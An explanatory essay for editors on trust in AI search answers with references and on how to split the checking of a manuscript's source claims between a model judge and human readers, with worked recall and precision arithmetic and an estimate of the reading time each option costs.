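In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. Everyone saw the same wording, but only some saw links to references. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

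Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. That is a fair summary of their results, but the invalid references in their test were hard to spot, since each altered answer had only one bad link and most people would have had to click it to notice. The margin of error also allows for a drop in trust of about 0.05 points, half the original gain. In the smaller study, every random citation was irrelevant, which may be why its participants noticed more.

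Both experiments measured trust in general answers from early 2024, and neither counted the errors that an editor would miss. The gains in trust were small, especially in the larger study. The more useful finding for an editor is that people rarely looked at the citations.

Warnings alone don't solve this. When Li and Aral highlighted doubtful statements in orange, people trusted the answers less and spent less time on them. Those answers had no links, so the result doesn't show that readers would ignore sources if they had them. An editor who wants a real human check should put the passage beside the claim and ask the reader to mark the supporting words before showing them any verdict from a model. Planting a few errors in the batch will show how closely the reader is checking.

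### Dividing up 300 claims

Suppose a manuscript contains 300 claims about its sources. Two hundred concern exact words, and a string match settles them. The other 100 are paraphrases or claims that a passage supports a point, and ten of them are false, though the editor doesn't know which. A model judge compares each of these 100 with its source, with a recall of 87% and a precision of 91%, about what FaithDetector achieved on coding agents' reports.

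The judge catches 10 × 0.87 = 8.7 false claims. Since 91% of its flags are correct, it raises 8.7 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 9.6 flags. That leaves about 90 unflagged claims, of which 1.3 are false. The next table optimistically assumes that a person who reads a claim beside its source always judges it correctly.

| What the person reads | Claims read | False claims found | Claims read for each false one |
|---|---|---|---|
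| Everything the judge flagged | 9.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| A random 30 of the unflagged claims | 30 | 0.4 | 70 |
| The other 60 unflagged claims | 60 | 0.9 | 70 |

Reading the flagged claims is clearly worth the time. After that, the person has to read about 70 claims to find each remaining false one. At five minutes per claim, that takes nearly six hours, so a full check is worthwhile if leaving one error in would do more harm than losing six hours of the person's time. An error in a court filing or a table of drug doses easily could do that much harm, but one in a summary for an internal meeting probably wouldn't.

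The random sample is poor at finding the last errors. It has about a 64% chance of containing no false claims, and even a clean sample can't rule out as many as seven false claims among the 90. But it is good at exposing a judge that isn't working. If the judge had missed all ten false claims, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If the sample contains a false claim, the editor should read the rest.

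To prevent harm, it makes more sense to choose which claims to check by their consequences than at random. Kartáč and colleagues had models rate how much damage each claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 to 5, and weighted the ratings so that a 5 counts about 50 times as much as a 1. The best model's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the experts', but the experts agreed only moderately with each other, and the models seldom gave the top rating. An editor may do better with a fixed rule, such as checking every claim that involves a dose, a payment, a deadline or an accusation against a named person. If 15 of the unflagged claims qualify, checking them takes an hour and a quarter.

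These figures depend on the judge's recall, which may be quite different on a book or a contract. If recall were 50%, five false claims would remain among about 95, and a person would find one for every 19 claims read, or roughly every hour and a half. Reading everything would then be much more worthwhile. Precision would fall if fewer claims were false. If only one of the 100 were false, about half of the judge's flags would be false alarms. An editor who hasn't tested the judge on similar material should read all 100 claims, which takes a little over eight hours, and compare the results with the judge's verdicts to find out how much reading the next manuscript will need.
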